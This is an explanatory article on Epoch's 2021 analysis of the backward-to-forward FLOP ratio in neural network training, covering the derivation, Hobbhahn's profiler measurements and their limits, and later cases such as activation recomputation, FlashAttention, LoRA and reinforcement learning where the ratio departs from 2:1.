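# Epoch's 2021 estimate of the backward-to-forward FLOP ratio in neural network training

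## Why the backward pass should cost about twice the forward pass

The backward-forward FLOP ratio of a neural network is the number of arithmetic operations in the backward pass of its training divided by the number in the forward pass. Researchers use it to estimate how much computation went into training a model. They can count the forward operations from the network's layout, or use the developer's count if it is published, and then use the ratio to calculate the total for training. If the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass, training on an example once takes three times as many operations as the forward pass alone. In a 2021 analysis for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla worked out when the ratio is 2 and when it differs.

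### Passes, batches and FLOP

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by adjustable numbers called weights or parameters, adds up the products and passes the results to the next layer. In the forward pass, the computer runs examples through all the layers and computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The backward pass then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight, meaning how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. It uses backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, from the last to the first.

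Once the gradients are known, an optimizer updates the weights. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes each weight by its gradient times a small constant, the learning rate. The computer sums the gradients over a batch of B examples and updates the weights once per batch. For a language model, B counts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hobbhahn and Sevilla treat the update as part of the backward pass, a choice that matters only when batches are small.

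A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. It measures the amount of work, not speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. Most of the work in a network consists of multiply-adds, which multiply two numbers and add the result to a running sum. Some profilers (programs that record the operations a network performs) count a multiply-add as 1 FLOP, because chips execute it as a single instruction. Chip specifications usually count it as 2, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* does the same. The choice affects both passes equally, so it changes the training total by a factor of 2 but leaves the ratio unchanged.

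### One fully connected layer

Take a layer in which every input feeds every output, with 1,000 inputs, 500 outputs and therefore 500,000 weights, and give it a batch of 64 examples. To get one output for one example, the computer multiplies each of the 1,000 inputs by its weight and sums the products, which takes 1,000 multiply-adds or 2,000 FLOP. With 500 outputs and 64 examples, the forward pass comes to 64 million FLOP. In matrix notation the layer computes A = WX, where W holds the weights and X the inputs for the whole batch, and in general

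forward FLOP = 2 × inputs × outputs × B.

After this multiplication, most layers apply a simple function to each output, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. That adds about 32,000 operations in the example, few enough to ignore.

The backward pass reaches the layer from above. It brings the gradient of the loss with respect to each of the layer's outputs, for each example, in a matrix usually written δ. The computer now has two jobs. It needs the gradient for the weights, so that it can update them. It also needs the gradient for the layer's inputs, because those inputs are the outputs of the layer below, and backpropagation cannot continue downward without it. The chain rule gives both as matrix multiplications (the superscript T means that rows and columns swap places):

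gradient for the weights = δXᵀ

gradient for the inputs = Wᵀδ

The gradient for one weight is a sum over the 64 examples, so it takes 64 multiply-adds. For 500,000 weights, that makes 64 million FLOP. The gradient for one input in one example is a sum over the 500 outputs that the input feeds, so it takes 500 multiply-adds. The batch has 64,000 such inputs, so their gradients also take 64 million FLOP. The backward pass therefore takes 128 million FLOP before any weight update, compared with 64 million for the forward pass.

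Each backward multiplication takes as many FLOPs as the forward one, whatever the sizes of the matrices. Multiplying two matrices takes a number of FLOPs equal to twice the product of the three dimensions involved, and here those are always the number of inputs, the number of outputs and the batch size. Only the dimension that the computer sums over changes. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a 2025 chapter of *How To Scale Your Model* by researchers then at Google DeepMind, reaches the same two-to-one ratio for a matrix of any shape. This count assumes that the computer has kept the results of the forward pass in memory. Some training runs discard them and recompute them, which adds work.

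### The first layer and the weight update

The backward-to-forward ratio is lower for the first layer. Its inputs are the data, such as the pixels of an image, and training does not change the data, so it doesn't need a gradient with respect to them. Without that multiplication, the layer's backward pass takes the same number of FLOP as its forward pass.

The weight update raises the ratio. SGD performs one multiplication and one addition per weight for each batch. In the example, that is 1 million FLOP, or 1/64 of the forward pass. With a batch size of one, the forward pass would also take 1 million FLOP, so the update would add as much computation as another forward pass.

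Hobbhahn and Sevilla put these pieces into one equation:

ratio = (first layer's forward FLOP + 2 × other layers' forward FLOP + weight update) / (first layer's forward FLOP + other layers' forward FLOP)

Epoch then considers the extreme cases, where either the first layer or the rest of the network dominates the computation, and the weight update takes either a negligible amount of computation or as much as the forward pass.

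| Where most of the computation happens | Negligible weight update | Weight update as large as the forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 1:1 | 2:1 |
| Other layers | 2:1 | 3:1 |

The 2:1 ratio in the lower left is the one that matters in practice, because modern networks are deep and train on large batches. The upper right is also 2:1, but only by coincidence, because the extra FLOPs from a compute-heavy update offset those saved by skipping the gradient that the first layer does not need.

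For fully connected networks under SGD the equation becomes much shorter. Let f be the first layer's share of the forward FLOP. The gradients then cost f + 2(1 − f), or 2 − f, forward passes. A network with P weights takes 2PB FLOP for the forward pass and 2P for the update, so the update adds 1/B. Hence

ratio = 2 − f + 1/B.

Setting f to 0 or 1, and B to 1 or a very large number, gives the four entries of the table. With a large batch, the ratio is 1.9 for a network of ten layers that use equal compute (f = 0.1) and 1.99 for a network of a hundred such layers. The update adds 0.125 to the ratio at a batch size of 8 and less than 0.02 at 64. The ratio is near 3 only when the first layer is very small and the network is trained on one example at a time.

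In a language model, f is practically zero. The first layer looks up a stored vector, called an embedding, for each token, and Epoch AI counts that lookup as 0 FLOP. Training normally adjusts the embeddings too, so the first matrix multiplication after the lookup needs both gradients, like any other.

### Reused weights

In convolutional layers, long standard in image recognition, the update is small relative to the forward pass even when the batch is a single image. Such a layer slides a small filter across the image and applies the same weights at every position. Its forward pass takes about 2 × weights × positions FLOP per image, while an SGD update still takes 2 × weights. The last term of the formula therefore falls from 1/B to 1/(B × positions).

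Real convolutional layers apply their weights at many positions. Iandola (2016), a Berkeley doctoral thesis titled *Exploring the Design Space of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks at Large Scale*, tabulates figures for an image classifier called Network-in-Network. One layer applies about 614,000 weights at 27 × 27 = 729 positions, so even with a batch of one image, its update takes 1/729 as many FLOP as its forward pass. The whole network has about 7.6 million weights and needs some 2.2 billion FLOP per image for the forward pass, so its update takes 0.7% as many at the same batch size. For SGD, these figures support Hobbhahn and Sevilla's conclusion that updates play basically no role in convolutional networks.

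Language models also reuse their weights. Every token in a text goes through the same matrices, so B has to count tokens rather than documents.

### Other optimizers

SGD uses about as few operations as an optimizer can. Adam, for years the usual choice for language models, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and uses both to set the step size. Hobbhahn and Sevilla estimate that Adam takes roughly 18 FLOP per parameter, nine times as many as SGD, so the last term of the formula becomes 9/B. Their estimate is probably somewhat high, because they count 3 FLOP per weight for each of two corrections that need only one division, since the divisor is the same for every weight. A count of 14 seems closer.

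Either figure would matter for tiny batches. With 18 FLOP per parameter and one example at a time, the ratio in a deep fully connected network would be about 11, and even Network-in-Network would use 6% of a forward pass's FLOP on each update. The term is negligible at the scale of language models. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained most of their models with Adam on batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, or 524,288 tokens, which makes 9/B about 0.00002.

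Some newer optimizers do not fit this formula, because they do not use a fixed number of FLOP per weight. Muon, which the developers of Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5 used, runs a series of matrix multiplications on the gradients at every step. According to *Gram Newton-Schulz*, a 2026 proposal for making Muon faster, the standard procedure takes T(4mn² + 2n³) FLOP for a weight matrix with sides n and m, where n is the shorter side and T, the number of rounds, is 5. For a square matrix this comes to 30n³. The forward pass takes 2n²B, so the update adds 15n/B to the ratio, a term that grows with the width of the model.

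Muon still adds little to the ratio at realistic sizes. *How To Scale Your Model* gives an example with a model width of 8,192 and a batch of 4 million tokens. At those sizes, Muon raises the ratio from 2 to about 2.03, although its contribution is more than ten thousand times Adam's at the same batch size. The effect on training time can be larger. *Gram Newton-Schulz* puts Muon's Newton-Schulz procedure at between 2% and 17% of total training time, depending on the batch and the hardware setup.

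### From the ratio to 6ND

For transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, the ratio leads to a very compact rule. Nearly all of a transformer's weights sit in matrices that every token passes through once per forward pass. Each weight takes part in one multiply-add per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token going forward. The backward pass needs twice that, 4N. Over D training tokens the total is

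training compute ≈ 6ND.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, set this out in January 2020. Their full forward count per token was 2N + 2 × layers × context length × width, where width is the length of the vector that represents a token. The second term covers attention, the step in which each token draws on other tokens in its context. They dropped this term, leaving 2N, because it is small when the width is well above a twelfth of the context length. With a context of 1,024 tokens and a width of 1,600, attention adds about 5%. They simply wrote that the backward pass takes approximately twice the compute of the forward pass, which brought the total to 6N per token.

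Leaving out attention makes the total slightly too low but does not change the ratio. Attention multiplies computed values by each other, not by weights, and the backward pass needs a gradient for each of the two factors. It therefore again takes two multiplications for every one in the forward pass, so How To Scale Your Model puts the training FLOPs of attention at three times its forward FLOPs.

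For example, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the largest size in the 2020 study, would be trained on about 131 billion tokens over the study's standard schedule of 250,000 updates. The rule gives 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, with 0.4 × 10²¹ for the forward passes and 0.8 × 10²¹ for the backward passes.

Researchers have sometimes defined N differently. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, while Hoffmann and colleagues counted every parameter in their 2022 study, known as Chinchilla. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) compares the two definitions and applies the factor of 6 to both. EleutherAI, an open research group, writes P for parameters and splits the 6PD into 2PD for the forward pass and 4PD for the backward pass.

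### Who used the ratio first

The factor of 3 for a full training step predates all of these rules. In *Convolutional Neural Networks at Constrained Time Cost*, He and Sun (2014) wrote that training time per image is roughly three times the testing time, "one for forward propagation and two for backward propagation". They gave no derivation, and their claim was about time, though it appeared in a passage on theoretical complexity.

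In the 2016 thesis, Iandola, who cites He and Sun for the factor, explains that the backward pass computes one gradient for the weights and one for the data, and that each takes as much computation as the entire forward pass. He says to count the operations for inference, which is a forward pass alone, and multiply by 3. He makes no exception for the first layer and does not count the weight update.

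OpenAI then used the same factor to chart the growth of AI training in *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute". The analysis multiplies the number of multiply-adds in a forward pass by 2 to get FLOP, by 3 "for forward and backward pass", and then by the number of examples and the number of times training runs through them. For a large ResNet image classifier, this gives 11.4 billion × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million images × 128 runs through the data, or about 10¹⁹ FLOP. The 2 × 3 is the 6 in the later rule. OpenAI did not derive the 3, and its labels are inconsistent. In the calculation for the speech recognizer Deep Speech 2, the 3 appears next to "add-multiply" and the 2 next to "backprop". The product is the same, and a modest error in the ratio would have made little difference because OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of 2 or 3.

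By 2021, the ratio had been in print for seven years, and its users mostly treated it as a constant. Hobbhahn and Sevilla showed how it depends on the first layer, the batch size, the type of layer and the optimizer. Hobbhahn also compared the predictions with a profiler's counts.

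## What Hobbhahn measured in 2021, and how far it can be trusted

Hobbhahn ran all the experiments and wrote up the results with Sevilla. The work was part of the project "Parameter, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning", which needed the ratio to turn forward-pass counts into estimates of training compute. The analysis is dated 13 December 2021 on the forum LessWrong. Epoch was not founded until April 2022, according to its impact report for that year. *Announcing Epoch* lists both men among the seven founding members, and Epoch later republished the analysis as its own.

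Hobbhahn had already posted a companion study, which he wrote alone, on what share of a chip's peak speed a training run achieves. To calculate that share, he needed the number of operations in the forward and backward passes.

### Thirteen image classifiers

For the companion study, Hobbhahn ran 13 standard image classifiers: five ResNets, a wide ResNet, four VGG networks, AlexNet, MobileNet and EfficientNet. He ran them on a Tesla P100, an NVIDIA chip, in Google Colab, a service for running code on Google's computers. He gave them inputs the size of a 224 × 224 color image, either in random batches or from the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures.

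Hobbhahn counted the FLOP in the forward pass with three small packages (fvcore, ptflops and pthflops) and the profiler built into PyTorch, the software he used to run the networks. All four gave very similar numbers, but none could count the backward pass. The only tool he had for that was an NVIDIA profiler that works with the company's Nsight Systems software. He also tried another NVIDIA profiler, dlprof, but could not install it in Colab and got no FLOP counts from it on a different computer. He could therefore check the first NVIDIA profiler's forward counts against the other four tools, but not its backward counts.

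Hobbhahn checked whether the profiler was consistent. A batch of 64 images should take 64 times as many FLOP as one image, but for some networks the profiler's counts did not scale this way in either the forward or the backward pass. He then went through AlexNet operation by operation. Where the profiler worked properly, its forward count was exactly twice fvcore's, because it counts a multiply-add as 2 FLOP and fvcore counts it as 1. The profiler missed some operations, recording 0 FLOP for them, and counted others more than once for reasons he could not find. In the worst case he describes, it counted a single operation 16 times in the forward pass of VGG13.

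Hobbhahn deleted the duplicate entries, which made the counts at different batch sizes slightly more consistent. He could not restore the missing operations, so his cleaned data still contain undercounts.

Hobbhahn found a ratio of 2:1 for convolutional and linear (fully connected) layers, and 1:1 for ReLU, dropout (which sets randomly chosen values to zero during training) and pooling (which merges neighboring values into one). Almost all the arithmetic is in the convolutional and linear layers, so the ratio for a whole network should be very close to 2:1. Hobbhahn also calculated whole-network ratios for one image, for one batch and for a full run through the data, and most were around 2:1.

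MobileNet and EfficientNet were outliers. Hobbhahn assumed that the profiler had miscounted their inverted bottleneck layers, which increase the number of channels in an image, filter each channel separately and then reduce the number again. This is plausible, since these layers, like others, need one gradient for their weights and one for their inputs, and nothing in the theory implies a different ratio. He also used miscounting to explain why the two networks achieved only about 4% of peak speed. But miscounting does not explain this well, because the share was also low when he calculated it from fvcore's forward count multiplied by 3, which does not use the NVIDIA profiler's FLOP count.

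### Small networks built to test the formula

In the December analysis, Hobbhahn and Sevilla tested the parts of their formula separately, using NVIDIA's pyprof profiler. They removed from its counts the operations they believed it had counted twice. They also added one multiplication per weight to the SGD update, because they believed the profiler had left out the multiplication by the learning rate.

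Hobbhahn's first test network, LinearNet, has three fully connected layers. The backward pass took as many FLOP as the forward pass in the first layer and twice as many in the other two. The weight update took 2 FLOP per weight. A small convolutional network showed the same pattern in its layers, but its update took very few FLOP compared with the layers. When Hobbhahn increased the batch size, the FLOP in the layers grew in proportion and the FLOP for the update stayed the same.

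To test depth, he put varying numbers of extra convolutional layers into the middle of a small network. With none, the ratio was well below 2:1, and it approached 2:1 as he added more. The published code makes it possible to work out what the ratios should have been. For 224 × 224 color images, the first layer does 43% of the forward multiply-adds in the version without extra layers, so the formula gives 1.57. With 100 extra layers, the first layer's share falls to 2% and the ratio rises to 1.98. (The code applies one layer 100 times, so the extra layers all share the same weights. This makes the update smaller, but in a convolutional network the update hardly counts anyway.)

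Hobbhahn built another network, OneNet, as the opposite extreme from LinearNet. LinearNet takes the 150,528 numbers that make up a color image and passes them through layers of 4,096, 128 and 10 units. Its first layer holds 616.6 million of its 617.1 million weights. OneNet has the same layer sizes but takes a single number as input, so its first layer holds only 4,096 of about 530,000 weights. The table compares the formula's predictions for these two networks and the small convolutional network with what Hobbhahn and Sevilla report. The predictions ignore biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs.

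| Network | First layer's share of forward FLOP | Predicted ratio, B = 1 | Predicted ratio, B = 64 | Reported result for large batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearNet | 99.9% | 2.00 | 1.02 | approaches 1:1 |
| OneNet | 0.8% | 2.99 | 2.01 | approaches 2:1 |
| Small convolutional network | 43% | 1.57 | 1.57 | no visible change with batch size |

The reported limits agree with the predictions. Hobbhahn and Sevilla also write that OneNet shows the theoretical maximum of 3:1 in practice, which fits the 2.99 for a batch of one, but that result depends on their correction. If the profiler recorded only one of the two operations per weight in the update, as they believed, the uncorrected ratio for OneNet would have been about 2.5. The correction is reasonable, because SGD does multiply every gradient by the learning rate, but it means that they measured only half of the update and calculated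 the other half. With large batches, the correction makes no difference.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

Hobbhahn also measured several ResNets at different batch sizes, and some of their ratios differed from 2:1. He and Sevilla thought the profiler had missed certain operations, as it was known to do. This explanation is hard to test because a missed operation lowers the ratio if it is in the backward pass and raises it if it is in the forward pass, so undercounting could account for a deviation in either direction. Listing the missed operations in each ResNet and adding their FLOP by hand would have settled the matter, but the analysis does not do this.

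Removing duplicates also took some judgment, especially in the backward pass. The theory predicts two matrix multiplications of equal size for each layer, one for each gradient. Whoever cleans the records must therefore decide whether two equal entries are two gradients or one gradient that the profiler counted twice, and someone who expects a 2:1 ratio may choose the answer that produces it. Nothing suggests that Hobbhahn made this mistake, but he had no other tool to check the backward counts.

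The disagreement over multiply-adds is less serious. It would affect the ratio only if someone divided the NVIDIA profiler's backward count by fvcore's forward count, which would give 4:1 for an ordinary layer. In the companion study, Hobbhahn halved all the profiler's numbers to make them comparable with the others.

A larger gap is that Hobbhahn tested no transformers. His networks were all image classifiers or small fully connected networks, and none used attention. The 2:1 ratio for language models is therefore supported by the derivation and the measurements for linear layers, which also make up most of a transformer.

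Hobbhahn wrote in the companion study that he had no previous experience in estimating FLOP and might have made "rookie mistakes". At the end of the December analysis, he and Sevilla say they "cannot completely rule out a mistake". The layer-by-layer counts are their best evidence, because anyone can check them by hand for a small network. The whole-network figures for the ResNets add little, since they agree only roughly with the theory and are the most affected by the profiler's faults.

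The team did not find a better tool soon afterwards. Sevilla, Hobbhahn and three colleagues posted a guide to estimating training compute, which is now an Epoch AI publication. A reader suggested checking its estimates against an exact count for an open model such as GPT-J. The reply was that "profilers are surprisingly buggy" and that a way to measure compute directly in PyTorch would help a lot. When a reader later asked Hobbhahn whether profilers had become more accurate, he said he had not tested them since.

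### Objections on the forum

Readers on LessWrong raised several objections to the December analysis. One argued that the ratio should always be 3:1 in dense networks, because each connection requires one operation in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. The count is right, but 3:1 is the ratio of total training operations to forward-pass operations. One of the authors replied that the backward-forward ratio is 2:1.

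Another reader thought FLOP counts might be misleading because they leave out running time. In their experience, gradient code written by hand took two to three times as long as the original function, which is about what the operation counts suggest. Software that derives the gradients automatically often took ten times as long, or had done so five years earlier. Sevilla answered that OpenAI had compared its theoretical counts with GPU time and found a rough match. The team added in a further reply that operation counts are better for comparing methods across years and hardware, while GPU time is better for measuring the cost of a particular setup.

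The results of Hobbhahn's companion study make it unlikely that a training step took ten times as long as the forward pass in his setup. A training step contains about three forward passes' worth of operations, so if it took that long, it could use at most 30% of the chip's peak speed, even if the forward pass ran at full speed. For most networks, he found that training used between 30% and 75%. However, he measured time on the GPU, which can leave out some of the overhead.

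One reader also found two apparent errors in the theory section's table of operations, but thought they canceled out and left the ratio at 2:1. The table mislabels the gradient for the second layer's inputs as the gradient for its outputs, and it omits the transposes. The FLOP formulas next to these expressions are correct, so these problems don't change the ratio.

Another reader disputed the count of 18 FLOP per parameter for Adam, for the same reasons that favor a count of 14. Using 14 instead of 18 changes the ratio by only 0.03 in a deep fully connected network with a batch size of 64.

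### Later counts

PyTorch users have since gained a tool that counts operations in both passes as they run. An early version counted each multiply-add as one operation. According to a post in *The "Ideal" PyTorch FLOP Counter*, a thread on PyTorch's developer forum, doubling its counts brought them into line with those from XLA, a machine learning compiler. In another thread, *Estimate theoritical FLOPs of backward pass of a DNN*, a user ran the corrected version on LeNet-5, a small image classifier, and found that the backward count for a fully connected layer was twice the forward count. This confirms Hobbhahn's result for linear layers with a different tool. The user could not work out a formula for the convolutional layers.

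Exact operation counts also support the derivation. *An Efficient Training Algorithm for Models with Block-wise Sparsity* (2025) includes a proof that counts every operation in the backward pass of a two-layer network. For N examples and a network with m₁ inputs, m₂ hidden units and m₃ outputs, the main terms are 2Nm₁m₂ + 4Nm₂m₃. The forward pass takes about 2Nm₁m₂ + 2Nm₂m₃, so the backward-to-forward ratio is 1:1 in the first layer and 2:1 in the second. The remaining terms are small when the batch is large.

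The backward-to-forward ratio for a convolution depends on how the operations are counted. *Activation Map Compression through Tensor Decomposition for Deep Learning* (2024) gives a formula with two convolutions in the backward pass, one of which computes the input gradient. The formula counts that convolution over the positions in the layer's input, but counts the forward pass over the positions in the layer's output. These counts are the same if the filter moves one pixel at a time and the image keeps its size. If the filter moves two pixels at a time, the input has four times as many positions as the output, and the formula gives a ratio of roughly 5:1. Each multiply-add in the forward pass requires only one in the input gradient, so most of the extra operations would be multiplications by zero, which a program can skip. Hobbhahn measured 2:1 in the second layer of his small convolutional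 network, where the filter moves two pixels at a time.

For transformers, *ForgeTrain* (2026), a paper on building training software with AI, replaces the 6ND rule with a separate count for each type of operation. It counts twice as many FLOP in the backward pass as in the forward pass for every matrix multiplication and for the core of attention. That core makes up 18.8% of all training FLOP in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and sequences of 4,096 tokens. *Better Models, Faster Training* (2026) gives a backward-to-forward ratio of 2.5 for an attention program, with 2.0 from computing gradients and 0.5 from recomputing discarded results. Both papers use formulas, so they support the reasoning behind the ratio but don't measure it.

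Two other recent papers count the operations a transformer executes but report only totals, which cannot be split into forward and backward passes. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for automated research on language models, gives one combined figure per token. *Asymmetric Looped Transformers* (2026) reports about 1,135 billion FLOP per training step, including recomputation, for a model of 60 million parameters on an H100, a newer NVIDIA chip. *BARTER* (2026), which presents a method for training sparse networks, derives separate forward and backward counts from the operations it observes during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. For training from scratch, it assumes that the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass.

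## Where the two-to-one ratio fails

Hobbhahn and Sevilla modeled standard training, in which the computer runs each example forward once, stores the results, and then computes two gradients for every layer after the first. But developers often discard stored results to save memory, leave most of the weights unchanged, or run the model forward many times for each backward pass. These changes add or remove whole matrix multiplications, so they can move the ratio well away from 2 even in a deep network with a large batch.

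### Recomputing the forward pass

The backward pass needs the activations, the intermediate results that each layer produces in the forward pass, and these take up a lot of memory in large models. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, calculated that a layer of width *h* with *a* attention heads stores about *sh*(34 + 5*as*/*h*) bytes for a sequence of *s* tokens. Their example is GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters, 96 heads and a width of 12,288. By this formula, its 96 layers together store about 275 GB for a single sequence of 2,048 tokens. The NVIDIA A100 chips in their experiments have 80 GB of memory each.

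Activation recomputation reduces the memory needed. The computer keeps only the input to each layer, about 5 GB for the same sequence, and runs the layer forward again when the backward pass reaches it. This repeats every multiplication in the forward pass, so the backward phase takes as much computation as 3 forward passes instead of 2, and a whole training step takes as much as 4 instead of 3. For a language model, the chips perform about 8ND FLOP: 2ND for the forward pass, 2ND for the repeat and 4ND for the gradients. For the earlier model with 1.5 billion parameters, this raises the total from 1.2 × 10²¹ to 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

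Korthikanti and colleagues timed recomputation on one layer of a model with 22 billion parameters. The forward pass took 7.7 milliseconds. The backward pass took 11.9 milliseconds without recomputation and 19.5 with it, so recomputation made the two passes together 39% longer, compared with the 33% expected from the FLOP count. They attribute the difference to an optimization that speeds up the ordinary backward pass by letting chips communicate while they compute. Running times are a poor way to measure the FLOP ratio, since even without recomputation the backward pass took only 1.5 times as long as the forward pass, although it performs twice as many FLOP.

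Recomputation can repeat only part of the forward pass, so a developer who mentions it may have used fewer than 8ND FLOP. Korthikanti and colleagues proposed repeating only the core of attention, whose activations take up a lot of memory but need few FLOP to recompute. In GPT-3, this saves 70% of the activation memory and adds 2.7% to the FLOP of a training step, so the ratio rises from 2 to only about 2.08.

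"Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models" also distinguishes model FLOP, which one forward and one backward pass require, from hardware FLOP, which the chips actually perform. Recomputation increases only hardware FLOP. The paper reports a model FLOP utilization of 42.1% for a model with 530 billion parameters trained using full recomputation. The chips performed about a third more FLOP than the model required, so hardware FLOP utilization must have been about 56%. Multiplying chip-hours by peak speed and model FLOP utilization gives the FLOP required, while using hardware FLOP utilization instead gives the FLOP performed.

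Recent papers often report the required FLOP. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) and *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) both leave recomputation out of their utilization figures. According to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026), one advantage of this measure is that implementation choices such as recomputation affect it less than they affect counters on the chip. But readers can't tell from a total based on 6ND whether the chips did a third more work than that.

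### Attention kernels

The core of attention is two matrix multiplications. The first compares each token's query with every other token's key, producing a table of scores. Another step turns the scores into weights, and the second multiplication uses these weights to combine the tokens' values. The backward pass needs the usual two multiplications for each of these, or four in all. *LazyFlash* (2026), a method for fine-tuning on long texts, starts from this count of two multiplications in the forward pass and four in the backward pass.

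FlashAttention, a family of GPU programs (kernels) for computing attention, performs a fifth matrix multiplication in the backward pass. The table of scores has a row and a column for every token, so storing it for long texts takes too much memory. FlashAttention discards the table and multiplies the queries by the keys again during the backward pass. That makes five multiplications in the backward pass and two in the forward pass, a ratio of 2.5:1. *FlashAttention-3* (2024) multiplies forward FLOP by 2.5 to get backward FLOP. The version for 4-bit numbers described in *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) still performs five multiplications in the backward pass.

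The extra multiplication saves time as well as memory. *FlashAttention-2* (2023) reports that the approach cuts memory use by a factor of 10 to 20 and makes the backward pass two to four times as fast, because the chip spends less time reading and writing large tables.

The ratio of 2.5 applies only to the core of attention. If that core accounts for a share c of the forward FLOP, the ratio for the whole model is 2 + c/2. In GPT-3, with sequences of 2,048 tokens, c is about 2.7% and the ratio is 2.01. The ratio rises more in small models with longer sequences. *ForgeTrain* gives a share of 26.5% for a model with 130 million parameters and sequences of 4,096 tokens, which would make the ratio 2.13.

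*LazyFlash* lowers the ratio instead. Its forward pass computes attention in full, but its backward pass skips some blocks of queries, mostly those with small gradients, and gives the remaining blocks more weight to compensate. If it kept half the blocks, the ratio for attention would fall from 2.5 to about 1.25.

### Frozen weights

Fine-tuning often changes only a small set of added weights. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the developer freezes each weight matrix W, adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, and trains only B and A. The computer then doesn't have to calculate a gradient for W.

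*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 Thinking Machines Lab article by John Schulman, calculates the savings for an n × n matrix. Full fine-tuning takes the usual three multiplications, or 3n² multiply-adds per token. LoRA skips the multiplication for the weight gradient, which leaves 2n², but its thin matrices add 6nr, where r, the rank, is their shorter side. The total, 2n² + 6nr, is slightly more than two-thirds of 3n² when r is small.

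Separating the passes gives n² + 2nr forward and n² + 4nr backward. For n = 4,096 and a rank of 16, the backward-to-forward ratio is 1.01 and the total is 67% of full fine-tuning. The savings shrink at higher ranks. At rank 256, the ratio is 1.11 and the total is 79%. At rank 512, the highest Thinking Machines Lab tried, the ratio is 1.20 and the total is 92%. The article notes that its calculation also omits attention. The core of attention has no weights to freeze, so its ratio stays at 2:1 or more, and LoRA saves proportionally less on long texts.

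LoRA still needs the input gradients because the layers below contain trainable matrices. If all the frozen layers come before the first trainable one, they need no gradients. *Innata-0* (2026) reports using a frozen network to process the data before a trainable transformer receives it. Over 677 updates, each GPU performed 8.84 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train the transformer and 2.01 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to run the frozen network forward. The count assumes a 2:1 ratio for the transformer, which gives a ratio of 1.19:1 for the two networks together.

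### Training on generated text

In reinforcement learning, a language model generates answers to problems, a scoring system rewards the good ones, and training makes similar answers more likely. Generating an answer takes only forward passes, so *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts 2N FLOP for each token generated and the usual 6N for each token used in an update.

Let q be the average number of times that training uses each generated token. The forward passes then cost 2N + 2Nq per generated token and the backward passes cost 4Nq, so

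ratio = 2q / (1 + q).

If training uses every token once, the ratio is 1:1 and the total is 8N FLOP per token, the figure in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026). If training uses one token in four, the ratio is 0.4:1. Reusing the same tokens many times would bring the ratio back toward 2:1.

Developers have good reasons to train on only some of the generated text. GRPO, a common method, samples a group of answers to each problem and compares their rewards. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) points out that when every answer in a group succeeds or every answer fails, there is no difference in reward to learn from, so a developer can skip the group. Other developers keep only correct answers. If it takes 16 attempts of equal length to get one correct answer, and training uses that answer once, the ratio is 0.12:1.

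Some setups add more forward passes. GRPO often runs a frozen reference model over the text to stop the trained model from drifting too far from it, which adds 2N per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 10N per token with the reference model and 8N without it. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also counts 10N, or 12N if the software uses a separate pass to calculate how likely the model was to write each token before the update. For its 3.09-billion-parameter model, this separate pass raises the total from about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ to 5.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The same paper tests evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and never compute a gradient.

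| Training setup | Forward FLOP per generated token | Backward FLOP per generated token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token used once | 4N | 4N | 1:1 |
| Same, with a reference model | 6N | 4N | 0.67:1 |
| Same, with a reference model and a separate probability pass | 8N | 4N | 0.5:1 |
| One token in four used once | 2.5N | N | 0.4:1 |
| Evolution strategies | 2N | 0 | 0:1 |

These figures leave out attention and the compute used to score the answers, which can be large if another language model does the scoring. They also assume that the model generates all the text it trains on. One method in *SFT-then-RL* instead mixes seven generated answers with one ready-made expert solution, which takes only 6N FLOP per token because the model doesn't have to generate it. With the paper's figures for that method, the ratio is about 1.12.

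The count of 8N FLOP per token fits the best-known public example, the reinforcement learning of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that this training took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for some 2 trillion generated tokens. The base model, DeepSeek-V3, uses 37 billion parameters for each token, according to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, a guide to counting compute. Multiplying 8 by 37 billion and 2 trillion gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, while the usual factor of 6 would give 4.4 × 10²³.

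### Looped models and other cases

A looped language model sends each token through the same block of layers several times. Each loop takes one set of multiplications forward and two backward, so looping alone doesn't change the ratio. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its database of models, limits the 2:1 ratio to "non-recurrent dense models", which is stricter than necessary. The ratio falls when developers truncate backpropagation, computing gradients for only the last few loops to save memory and time.

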